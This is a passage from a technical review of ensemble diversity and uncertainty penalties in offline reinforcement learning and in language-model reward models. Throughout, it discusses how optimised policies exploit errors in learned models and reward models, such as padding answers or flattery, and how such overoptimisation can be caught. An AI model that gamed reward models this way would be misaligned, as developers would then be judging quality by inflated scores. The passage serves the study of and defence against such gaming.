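These gains are in accuracy after choosing a head, and Lee and colleagues did not test whether the spread between heads is calibrated. On an ordinary version of a celebrity-face benchmark, DivDis reached only 55% accuracy on the worst group. A method called JTT reached 81% when its developers tuned it with group labels, but only 41% without them.

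*Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduces D-BAT, which instead trains models one after another. The second model, $h_2$, minimises its ordinary loss on the training data plus $\alpha\,\mathcal A(h_1,h_2,\tilde x)$, where $\tilde x$ is an input from outside the training distribution and $\mathcal A$ penalises agreement with the first model, $h_1$.

The DivDis and D-BAT losses suit different unlabelled inputs. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and the two ensemble members should learn one rule based on the animal and one based on the background. If half the cows and half the camels stand on sand, the rules are independent and DivDis favours them. If the animal matches its usual background in 90% of the unlabelled images, the rules share 0.53 bits of information, so DivDis penalises the right pair. If every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass, the rules always contradict each other.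 D-BAT rewards this disagreement, but DivDis penalises the pair most because their mutual information is at its maximum. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that neither loss was best in all cases and that the performance of both depended heavily on how often the unlabelled inputs broke the correlation seen in training.

### Diverse adapters for reward models

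*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) trains one LoRA adapter per member and adds a diversity term that maximises the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If we place the members' adapter weights side by side in one matrix, its nuclear norm is larger when the weights point in different directions. For example, two identical columns of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 1.41, while two perpendicular ones have a norm of 2.

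The term adds little computation because it needs no extra inputs, but it measures diversity only in the weights. Two adapters can have perpendicular weights and still both score answers by length. Testing whether the term produces useful disagreement requires measurements on answers from an optimised policy.

### Choosing the inputs

Rewarding ensemble members for disagreeing on extra inputs requires choosing those inputs, and an optimiser can reach inputs outside the chosen set. Uniform sampling is practical for DNA sequences of eight bases, of which there are about 32,000. It does not work for text, because random strings of words are gibberish while a policy that pads its answers writes fluent sentences, so members trained to disagree on gibberish may still agree on the padded answers.

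One variant of MOD moves each random input one gradient step towards lower disagreement, then rewards disagreement there. This partly imitates an optimiser, which also benefits from inputs on which the members agree. But the variant does not look for high scores as an optimiser does, and its gradient steps need continuous inputs.

The policy is the natural source of unlabelled inputs for a reward model. A developer could sample its answers, train reward heads to fit the human comparisons but disagree on those answers, and ask people to judge the answers on which the heads disagree most. Bukharin and colleagues came close to this with adversarial training, but did not train the reward models to disagree.

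The timing of the samples affects which rules DivDis can separate. Early in training, most of the policy's long answers may still be informative, so a rule that scores length and a rule that scores information agree on them, and DivDis would push the heads away from learning one rule each. Once the policy has learned to pad, the two rules score its answers differently, but by then it has exploited the reward model. DivDis also separates only rules that differ on the sampled answers. Lee and colleagues treat two functions as equivalent if they agree on every unlabelled input, however much they differ elsewhere. If the policy stops padding and begins to flatter the reader, the developer needs a new sample.

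### Whether any member has the right rule

Disagreement about padding helps only if some ensemble member scores answers on information rather than length. Suppose an ensemble has one head that scores length and one that scores information, and padding raises the first head's score by 1 point and the second's by 0. Padding then raises the mean score by 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so an uncertainty penalty with $\beta = 1$ lowers the padded answer's overall score. A longer answer that adds information still gains the full point, because both heads score it 1 point higher.

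The right rule has less influence in a larger ensemble. If only one of $K$ heads holds it, the mean gain is $(K-1)/K$ and the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt K$, so the penalty cancels the gain only if

$$\beta \ge \frac{K-1}{\sqrt K}$$

That is 1.8 for five heads and 4.2 for twenty. Adding heads that repeat the popular mistake therefore weakens the warning.

If no ensemble member has learned the right rule, forced disagreement may still lower the padded answer's score, but for the wrong reason. One head might learn to give low scores to answers that contain a common punctuation mark, and the disagreement penalty would then also fall on good answers that use it. If members disagree about everything unfamiliar, the penalty becomes little more than a novelty detector. No diversity term can supply the right rule if the heads share frozen features that record only length.

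### The cost of forced disagreement

Forcing members to differ can make each of them worse. If two weak classifiers both give the correct class a probability of 0.6, they can move to 0.8 and 0.4 without changing their average. If two strong ones both give it 0.98, neither can go much higher, so they can differ substantially only if one gives it a much lower probability. If one drops to 0.58, the average falls to 0.78 and the ensemble's log loss on that input rises from 0.02 to 0.25.

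This fits the main finding of *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), that encouraging diversity can help ensembles of small networks but tends to harm ensembles of large ones. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues saw the same harm when they rewarded disagreement in language models. The drop in accuracy from repulsion between outputs on CIFAR-10 is also consistent with that finding.

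MOD, however, trains ensemble members to disagree away from the data, and it did not raise the average log loss on familiar inputs in the DNA or age experiments. Jain and colleagues found consistent harm only when $\gamma$ became too large. Most of their networks were small, with a single hidden layer of 50 units, but the age experiment used a convolutional network. The harm therefore seems to depend partly on where the members have to differ, though none of these tests used networks as large as a modern reward model.

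A developer could also avoid making the score itself worse by using two ensembles, since the uncertainty penalty uses the mean and the standard deviation separately. An ordinary ensemble could supply the mean, and a deliberately diverse one could supply the standard deviation. This would take more computation, and choosing $\beta$ would still require fresh labels for the policy's answers.

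## Uncertainty penalties in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed log of past experience, without new trials. It suits problems such as medical treatment and driving, where an untrained policy could do harm by experimenting. Since 2020, researchers have trained ensembles on the log, subtracted an estimate of the ensemble's uncertainty from the score and optimised policies against the result. This use of penalised ensembles under optimisation has the longest record of tests. Most of the tests use simulated robots, so researchers can run the finished policy in the simulator and measure its actual performance.

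The usual benchmark, D4RL, includes logs from three simulated robots: a running cheetah, a hopper and a two-legged walker. Each log has a name that describes the policy that produced it, such as "random", "medium" (a partly trained policy), "mixed" (the record of a training run) or "medium-expert". Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert policy gets 100.

### How value estimates run away

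A log is a list of transitions, each with a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. Most methods learn a Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each later step counts a little less than the one before, by a factor $\gamma$ such as 0.99. Training repeatedly applies the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

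where $\pi(s')$ is the action that the current policy would take next. The log contains $s'$ but may not contain that action, in which case nothing has ever corrected the estimate on the right. The policy prefers actions with high estimates, so it tends to pick overestimated ones, and the update then copies the overestimate back to earlier states. An agent that could still experiment would try the action and discover the mistake.

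Suppose a robot can stay or jump, and neither earns a reward. The log contains only staying, which leads back to the same state. The network extrapolates wrongly and always assigns jumping a value 1 point above staying. The policy therefore jumps, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the update for staying becomes $Q = 0.99 \times (Q + 1)$, which settles at 99. The true value is 0, so repeated updates have turned an error of 1 point into one of 99. If the network assigned jumping a value 2% above staying, every update would multiply the estimate by about 1.01, and it would grow without limit.

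An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, ran soft actor-critic, a method designed for agents that can experiment, on 18 of these robot logs. It scored 16 on average, while a policy that imitated the logged actions scored 50.

### Penalising a learned model

Model-based methods first learn to predict the next state and reward, then train the policy on imagined steps in the learned model. The policy can now try actions that the log lacks, but it will also exploit the model's mistakes. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, therefore replace the reward with

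$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

where $u$ is an upper bound on the error of the model's prediction. They prove that, for a large enough $\lambda$, no policy's penalised return in the model exceeds its true return. An optimiser then can't gain by fooling the model. The learned policy also does at least as well as any other policy does, less $2\lambda$ times the total $u$ that the other policy would meet along its way.

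The required $\lambda$ is large because one wrong prediction affects every later step. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $\lambda$ is 99, so an error bound of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.99, almost the maximum reward for a step. In practice, Yu and colleagues have no true bound on the error and choose $\lambda$ by trial. For $u$ they use the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts for the next state and reward. This is one member's estimate of the noise and does not include disagreement between members, so the penalty would be close to zero if five members confidently predicted five different next positions. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty in such methods as typically ensemble disagreement, which is true of many later methods but not of MOPO's formula.

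Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use disagreement as a cut-off. They divide state-action pairs into known and unknown ones, and change the learned model $\hat P$ so that every unknown pair leads to a state called HALT:

$$\hat P_p(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} \text{HALT with certainty} & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is unknown or } s = \text{HALT} \\ \hat P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

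The policy can never leave the HALT state and receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step there. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the practical version treats a state-action pair as unknown if any two ensemble members' predictions of the next state differ by more than a threshold.

The guarantee depends on when the best possible policy would first enter the unknown region. With rewards of at most 1 in size and $\gamma = 0.99$, true values lie between −100 and 100. If the best policy entered the unknown region after 100 steps, the learned policy could be up to 73 points worse. If it entered after 500 steps, the gap could be up to 1.3 points. The bound also adds $39{,}600\,\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the model error that the method tolerates in the known region. An error of 0.01 therefore adds 396 points, which is more than the full range of values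 and makes the guarantee empty. The theory is a good reason to be pessimistic, but it can't be used to certify any particular policy.

Penalised policies can outperform the behaviour in their logs. Yu and colleagues took a log of a cheetah running and changed the reward so that it also had to jump. Their policy scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best episode in the log and 2,971 for a policy trained in the same kind of model without a penalty. Both the reward penalty and the HALT state are still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a MOPO-style penalty to real robots, and *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends imagined runs when they enter untrusted regions, which is equivalent to a HALT state with a reward of zero.

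### Penalties and real model error

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six measures of uncertainty with the model's actual error. In one test, they trained a model on one log and measured its error on logs from other policies. In the other, they used inputs that an optimiser had found by training policies in the model without any penalty. They kept the five policies whose returns the model overestimated most and replayed each imagined step in the real simulator. The table gives the rank correlation between uncertainty and error for five of the measures.

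| Measure | Cheetah, other logs | Cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other logs | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest gap between two members (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
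| KL divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The best measure was the standard deviation of a deep ensemble, which combines the members' noise estimates with their disagreement. Optimisation weakened the three good measures considerably on the cheetah, but not on the hopper. Predicted noise probably does so well because these simulators are deterministic. With no noise to learn, a network's noise estimate reflects the size of its own errors.

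The penalties also detected model errors better than they detected unfamiliar inputs. The ensemble's standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.90 for the largest 10% of errors, compared with 0.79 for the 10% of steps farthest from the log. This is useful because the model is sometimes right about unfamiliar situations, which the policy can then use. The largest 1% of errors were harder to isolate. The AUROC was 0.93, but the average precision was only about 0.25, so most alarms at a typical threshold would be false.

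When Lu and colleagues tuned each task separately, the best penalty scale $\lambda$ ranged from 0.21 to 39, whereas Yu and colleagues had tried only 1 and 5. Tuning $\lambda$ together with the uncertainty measure, the number of models and the length of the imagined runs raised the average score from 34 to 65. But this tuning used simulator scores, which an engineer with only logged data would not have. A rule that adjusted $\lambda$ automatically, with the same settings for every task, reached 49.

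### The same methods with a perfect model

A penalty that tracks model error may still help for another reason. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the learned model with the simulator. The model then makes no errors, so all the usual penalties are zero, and one would expect the policy to improve. The table shows the results for MOBILE, a leading method that penalises model uncertainty, and for RAVL, the paper's alternative.

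| Log | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, medium | 75 | 72 | 79 | 76 |
| Hopper, medium | 107 | 17 | 91 | 102 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 113 | 6 | 110 | 107 |
| Walker, medium | 88 | 7 | 86 | 101 |

Sims and colleagues trace the failure to the short length of the simulated runs. Because model errors accumulate, these methods start each run from a logged state and simulate only a few steps. Suppose the logged positions run from 0 to 10, the robot moves at most 1 unit per step, and each run lasts five steps. The robot can reach position 15 only on the last step, so it never acts there and the value of that position is never trained. The update for position 14 still uses that value. Such untrained values can be far too high, and the policy then learns to head for those positions.

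In a small test environment with a perfect model, the usual method failed in this way, and correcting the values of 0.4% of the states it visited fixed the failure completely. On the benchmark, rewards would have had to be around 100 million to explain the estimated values, but the policy collected rewards below 10 in the learned model. Exploiting errors in the model's rewards therefore can't account for the explosion in estimated values.

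RAVL drops the model penalty and takes the lowest estimate from an ensemble of Q-functions. Sims and colleagues found that the older penalties correlate with the spread of such an ensemble, and conclude that those penalties had been fixing the last-step problem by accident. Model uncertainty grows away from the logged data, where states reachable only on the last step also tend to lie. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that learned models are very accurate on this benchmark, so a penalty on model error might matter more elsewhere. Even so, the higher scores were not enough to establish which error the penalty was correcting.

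### Taking the lowest of many value estimates

An and colleagues need no model of the robot. They train $N$ Q-functions, all towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{j=1,\dots,N} Q_j\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

which here leaves out a small bonus for varied actions. Agents that can experiment already used the lower of two estimates, and An and colleagues simply increased the number. If the estimates for an action are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected minimum is about $m - c_N\sigma$. The minimum therefore acts as an uncertainty penalty with $\beta = c_N$, which is about 0.6 for two members, 1.5 for ten and 3.0 for 500.

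The penalty grows slowly with the number of networks $N$, and An and colleagues needed 200 to 500 networks on the hopper logs. They found that performance was worst when the members' slopes with respect to the action pointed in similar directions. Suppose three members agree about the value of a logged action. All three predict a gain of 1 point per unit of change in the action's first component, but they predict 0.5, 0 and −0.5 for the second. The policy can move along the first component without meeting any disagreement, so the minimum subtracts nothing and leaves the members' shared error in the slope uncorrected, however many similar members one adds.

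Their method, EDAC, pushes the slopes apart. If $g_i$ is the gradient of $Q_i$ with respect to the action, scaled to length 1, each member minimises

$$\big(Q_i(s,a) - y\big)^2 + \frac{\eta}{N-1}\sum_{i \neq j} \langle g_i, g_j\rangle$$

averaged over the logged actions. The inner product is 1 when two slopes point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. The term needs no inputs from outside the log, unlike methods that reward disagreement on extra inputs, but it controls disagreement only close to logged actions.

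EDAC needed fewer than 50 networks on the hopper logs. Its average score over 18 logs was 85, about the same as the large plain ensembles (84). Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the value of unlogged actions without estimating uncertainty, averaged 74. Diversity mattered more on a log of only 5,000 steps in which people control a robotic hand to align a pen, where the plain ensemble scored 10 and EDAC scored 52.

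### How a shared penalty becomes a bonus

In An and colleagues' method, every ensemble member learns from the same pessimistic target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) show in *Why So Pessimistic?* that sharing a pessimistic target can make the final estimate too optimistic. They compare a shared target, the ensemble's mean minus one standard deviation, with independent targets, where each member learns from its own next-step estimate and the standard deviation is subtracted only at the end.

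Their proof covers infinitely wide networks, whose predictions are weighted sums of the training targets. Some weights can be negative. In a linear model, for instance, raising the target for an input lowers the prediction for an input on the opposite side of zero. In one example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the ensemble members' predictions have a spread of 0.5 at state-action pair $A$ and 1 at state-action pair $B$. A logged step leads to $B$, and raising that step's target by 1 lowers the prediction at $A$ by 1.

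1. The shared target for the logged step includes the penalty at $B$, so it falls by 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
2. Because of the negative weight, every member's prediction at $A$ rises by 0.9.
3. Subtracting the spread at $A$ removes 0.5, which leaves the estimate 0.4 above the one without any penalty.

With independent targets, each member's total deviation at $A$ is its own deviation there minus 0.9 times its deviation at $B$. If the two are unrelated, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.9^2}$, or 1.03, which the method subtracts from the estimate at the end. Independent targets can't produce a bonus, because a standard deviation is never negative. Without independent targets, Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 random simulations with linear models and, excluding those whose values might diverge, found a bonus for at least one pair in 221.

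The practical difference was largest in a set of mazes where a four-legged robot must learn to reach a goal from a log of arbitrary walks. In the large maze with one kind of log, independent ensembles of 64 scored 73 and independent ensembles of four scored 47, while the best earlier method in the comparison scored 40. Ensembles with shared targets failed completely in the medium and large mazes. The independent ensembles also used strong penalties, with $\beta$ of 4 or 8. On the simpler robot logs, increasing an ensemble with a shared minimum from 4 to 64 members hurt performance on 7 of 12 logs, whereas An and colleagues found that larger ensembles helped. The theorem does not resolve this disagreement because it concerns the standard deviation, not the minimum.

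Training 64 separate Q-functions ran at about a tenth of the speed of training one, so Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three faster kinds of ensemble. In one of these, the members share everything except their last layer, and training ran at 88% of the speed of a single Q-function. The faster ensembles were competitive with existing methods on the simpler robot logs, but in the mazes all three were unreliable and failed for most settings.

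### Penalties on actions outside the log

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found another weakness. Their method, PBRL, gives each member its own target and subtracts a multiple $\beta_{\text{in}}$ of the spread at the next step. But this changes what the networks learn only at logged pairs, and it was not enough to control their values elsewhere. PBRL therefore also trains on actions that the current policy chooses in logged states. The true outcome of such an action is unknown, so the target is the member's own estimate, lowered by the spread $U$:

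$$Q_k(s, a) - \beta_{\text{out}}\, U(s,a)$$

If three members value an unlogged action at 3, 4 and 5, their spread is 0.82 by Bai and colleagues' formula, and with $\beta_{\text{out}} = 1$ the new targets are 2.18, 3.18 and 4.18. All three fall by the same amount, so the mean drops but the spread stays the same. The next update subtracts again from these lower values, so the total fall depends on the strength and length of training as well as on the spread. Bai and colleagues start with a large $\beta_{\text{out}}$, reduce it over time and never let the target go below zero.

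PBRL's performance seems to depend mostly on the penalty on unlogged actions. It performed best with $\beta_{\text{in}}$ between 0.0001 and 0.01, which barely changes the targets. Bai and colleagues tried replacing the extra training with weight decay, a limit on how far layers stretch their inputs, or deliberately low starting values, but none of these controlled the value estimates adequately. Setting every target for unlogged actions to zero made the policy too cautious.

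PBRL scored an average of 74 across 15 logged datasets, and 77 with Osband and colleagues' random prior functions added. CQL averaged 67, MOPO 53, and a method that estimates uncertainty with dropout 50.

### Methods that estimate no uncertainty

CQL, the usual comparison, adds to the ordinary Q-function loss a term that lowers the values of actions the current Q-function rates highly and raises those of logged actions. Trabucco and colleagues use the same kind of term to train surrogates for molecule design. The term affects well-understood and poorly understood unlogged actions alike, so the policy stays closer to the logged data than an ensemble-based penalty would require.

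Sims and colleagues compared methods on 12 logs in 2024, taking some scores from earlier papers. Their figures give these averages.

| Method | What holds the values or the policy back | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the log | Copies logged actions | 36 |
| CQL | Lowers the value of unlogged actions | 62 |
| COMBO | Does the same with a learned model | 67 |
| MOPO | Penalises predicted noise in a learned model | 70 |
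| EDAC | Minimum over diverse Q-functions | 76 |
| RAVL | Minimum over Q-functions, with a learned model | 77 |
| MOBILE | Penalises uncertainty in a learned model | 80 |

Uncertainty estimates therefore help on this benchmark, though differences in tuning could explain part of the gap. An and colleagues saw the largest gains over CQL on logs of mediocre or random behaviour, where a policy has to depart from the logged actions. On narrow logs, CQL can do better. With an expert's demonstrations of the pen task, it scored 107, compared with 51 for Lu and colleagues' tuned model-based method. Ghasemipour and colleagues had to add a CQL-style term for narrow logs. They explain that an ensemble has no basis for predicting how badly poor actions turn out if the log contains none.

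### What carries over to reward models

A reward model scores a finished answer, so its training doesn't depend on the estimated value of a next state. An overestimate of 1 point therefore stays at 1 point instead of growing to 99. Ensemble members learn from human comparisons rather than from one another's predictions, so a penalty can't turn into a bonus through the training targets. The need for hundreds of members on the hopper task may also be specific to Q-functions.

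Compounding does not make shared errors easier to detect, though. Suppose three Q-functions with independent targets overrate jumping by 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 points. Their learned values for staying are about 79, 99 and 119. The average error and the spread both grow 99-fold, so the penalty still needs a $\beta$ of 5 to cancel the average error, as it would for three reward models with errors of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2.

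Lu and colleagues' test on policies that exploit a model's errors would work almost unchanged for reward models. A developer could optimise a policy against the ensemble without a penalty, collect human judgements of its answers and check whether the ensemble's members disagree strongly where its score is wrong. She would have to pay for the judgements, whereas robot researchers get the true values free from a simulator. The best $\beta$ would probably depend on the task and the number of members. The ensembles that needed less compute failed in the mazes, and reward ensembles might fail too, since they often share a pretrained network and differ only in small added parts.

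The experiment with the true simulator suggests another check. If an uncertainty penalty improves a chatbot, the ensemble's disagreement may have identified the bad answers, or the penalty may only have kept the policy close to its starting point. To distinguish these, the developer could compare the uncertainty penalty with a KL penalty that lets the policy move equally far. If the two penalties give equally good answers, the ensemble provided no extra benefit.

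## Reward models that report their own uncertainty

Researchers who study reward model uncertainty have no simulator that gives the true quality of an answer. They either measure the uncertainty on held-out human comparisons, without optimising anything, or optimise a policy and judge it with a larger reward model.

### Calibration before optimisation

In 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving trained ensembles of language reward models on resampled comparisons and used the members' disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label next. They reported negative results. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because all started from the same pretrained model.

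*RewardUQ* compares four common designs, each of which adds an uncertainty estimate to a pretrained language model.

| Design | What training changes | Source of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | Several small networks on top of a frozen language model | Spread of the heads' scores |
| Ensemble of adapters | A separate LoRA adapter and output layer for each member | Spread of the members' scores |
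| Monte Carlo dropout | The language model itself | Spread over random dropout patterns before the last layer |
| Bayesian linear head | One linear output layer on top of a frozen language model | Laplace approximation |

The dropout design uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The score of an answer is then a multiple of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which measures how much more probable training has made the answer, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

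Each design gives an answer $y$ a score $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, and $r \pm \beta u$ are the upper and lower bounds on the score. From these, *RewardUQ* derives bounds on the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$:

$$\overline{p} = \sigma\big(\overline r(y) - \underline r(y')\big), \qquad \underline{p} = \sigma\big(\underline r(y) - \overline r(y')\big)$$

Suppose two answers score 1 and 0, which implies a 73% preference for the higher-scoring one. If both scores have bounds of ±0.5, the preference lies between 50% and 88%. If the bounds are ±0.2, it lies between 65% and 80%.

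To test the bounds, *RewardUQ* sorts comparisons into bins by their lower bound and checks how often people preferred the answer that the bound applies to. If the average lower bound in a bin is 65% and people preferred the answer 60% of the time, the bin has an error of 5 points. If people preferred it 70% of the time, the error is zero. The expected bound calibration error is the average error over all bins. Upper bounds need no separate test, because a lower bound on the preference for $y$ also gives an upper bound on the preference for $y'$.

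Intervals that are too wide never increase this error, and a model that gave every preference a range of 0 to 100% would have a perfect score. *RewardUQ* therefore also ranks the designs by how often they are confident and right. A model counts as confident about a comparison if the score intervals of the two answers do not overlap. If $w$ is the share of comparisons that the model ranks correctly, $C_T$ the share on which it is confident and right and $C_F$ the share on which it is confident and wrong, the ranking score is

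$$\frac{C_T}{w + 0.2\,(1-w)} - \frac{C_F}{(1-w) + 0.2\,w}$$

Suppose a model ranks 80% of comparisons correctly and is confident about half of its correct rankings and a tenth of its incorrect ones. Its ranking score is 0.40/0.84 − 0.02/0.36 = 0.42. A model with unlimited intervals scores zero, as it should. But a model with no uncertainty, which is confident about every comparison, scores 0.40, almost as much as the first model, whose confidence is informative. The limits that *RewardUQ* sets on the two calibration errors when it tunes each design therefore matter a good deal.

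*RewardUQ* tuned the designs on about 62,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset and tested them on RewardBench. For the two language models it examined in detail, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, all four designs had an ordinary calibration error below 0.1 and a bound error below 0.01. The small bound error is weaker evidence than it seems, because the metric does not penalize wide intervals and the derivation of the bounds produces wide ones. The derivation assumes that one score is as far too high as its interval allows and the other as far too low. But if a model overrates both answers by the same amount, the errors cancel and the preference is right.

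The Bayesian linear head ranked highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of design. The two designs with a frozen language model did much better when that model had already been fine-tuned on about 26 million preference comparisons. On a general-purpose model, they did worse than the designs that adjust the language model. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to their greater overconfidence.

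A fine-tuned base has a drawback for uncertainty, because every head inherits any error that the 26 million comparisons built into the features.

*RewardUQ* trains no policy against its reward models, in order to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the many other influences on reinforcement learning. Its results therefore describe answers that were not selected for their reward scores.

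Some other reward models output a variance along with each score. *RewardUQ* classifies this variance as aleatoric, because it describes how much people differ in their judgements of an answer. A policy can find an answer that people would all judge the same way but the reward model scores wrongly, and the variance could be small there.

### Three ways to combine the scores

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) optimised against ensembles in a simulated setting like that of Gao and colleagues. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and the ensembles were trained on these labels. Each ensemble had five members that started from the same pretrained model but differed in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data. Because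 human annotators often disagree, Coste and colleagues also ran the experiment with a quarter of the labels reversed.

They compared three ways of combining five scores into one: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance. The table applies these rules, with $\lambda = 0.5$, to the earlier example of three answers, which scored 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2; 1, 3 and 5; and 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2.

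| Rule | Ordinary answer | Bad answer, members disagree | Bad answer, members agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Lowest score | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.99 | 1.67 | 3.99 |

Taking the lowest score and penalising the variance both rank the ordinary answer above the bad answer on which the members disagree. No rule ranks it above the bad answer on which they agree. Coste and colleagues argue that taking the lowest score prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer, but in the last column every member does. Doubling the spread of the scores quadruples the variance penalty but only doubles a penalty on the standard deviation, so the variance penalty barely affects ordinary answers and falls heavily on extreme ones.

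Coste and colleagues used best-of-n to search up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With reward models of 44 million parameters, all three rules (the mean, the lowest score and the variance penalty) raised the final judge's score by up to about 30% over the average for single reward models. When a quarter of the labels were reversed, the gain was up to about 75%, but the mean overoptimised. The lowest score and the variance penalty did not overoptimise with or without reversed labels.

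Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced it but did not remove it. With a KL penalty of 0.01, they removed it without noticeably lowering quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered the final quality considerably. The ensembles therefore let the policy move farther from its starting point before its quality fell. This is the clearest evidence in the study that disagreement between the reward models provides information that distance from the starting point alone does not.

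Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the ensemble members disagreed during training. When the policy optimised the mean score, the variance between members grew almost threefold with clean labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, it grew by only about 20%. The policy had been moving towards answers on which the members disagreed, and the penalty largely prevented this. Low variance at the end of training is still not evidence that the remaining errors are small, because the members can share the same errors.

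Ensembles needed little tuning in this setting. Four members did about as well as five, and most values of $\lambda$ worked. The gains persisted with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, about the size of the policy.

### Separate pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences to study how much the members of an ensemble need to differ. They pretrained a T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and which part of the text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were to summarise Reddit posts, to continue a conversation helpfully, and to write summaries consistent with a news article.

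The 25 models performed almost equally well on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the summary it scored highest out of 16, they picked different ones more than half the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries, then scored that summary with the other models. The table gives the average scores. The first model's score exceeded the scores from models with different pretraining, and the last column gives the share of that excess that also appeared in the scores from models with the same pretraining, calculated from the averages.

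| Reward model size | Model that chose | Same pretraining | Different pretraining | Share of the excess confirmed by same pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 | 73% |
| 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 | 71% |
| 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 53% |

An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed would therefore miss more than half of the overstatement detectable with separately pretrained models. It probably misses a larger share of the total overstatement, because separately pretrained models are trained on the same comparisons and can also share errors.

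To test the practical benefit, Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models and used a larger T5 model to judge the answers the ensembles selected against answers from the initial policy. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the judge preferred the selected answer, for reward models of 3 billion parameters.

| Task and ensemble | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Median | Lowest score |
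|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64, separate pretraining | 90.0 | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| Reddit summaries, best of 64, separate fine-tuning | 87.3 | 87.2 | 86.7 | 86.8 |
| Conversation, best of 32, separate pretraining | 81.6 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Conversation, best of 32, separate fine-tuning | 80.5 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 78.8 |

Single reward models averaged 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on conversation. For summaries, separate pretraining more than doubled the gain from using an ensemble. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean as an uncertainty penalty never beat using the plain mean in this table, as we would expect if the spread is only weakly related to the mean's error on ordinary answers. With the smallest reward models, the penalty did slightly better than the plain mean on summaries, 73.1% to 72.1%.

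Reinforcement learning moves the policy much farther than best-of-n does, so a penalty might help more there. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to convergence with several strengths of KL penalty. The table gives the judge's average score for the conversation task with the smallest reward models, where the damage was greatest.

| Reward model | KL penalty 0.1 | KL penalty 0.05 | KL penalty 0.025 |
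|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Separate fine-tuning, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Separate fine-tuning, mean minus standard deviation | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Separate pretraining, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Separate pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

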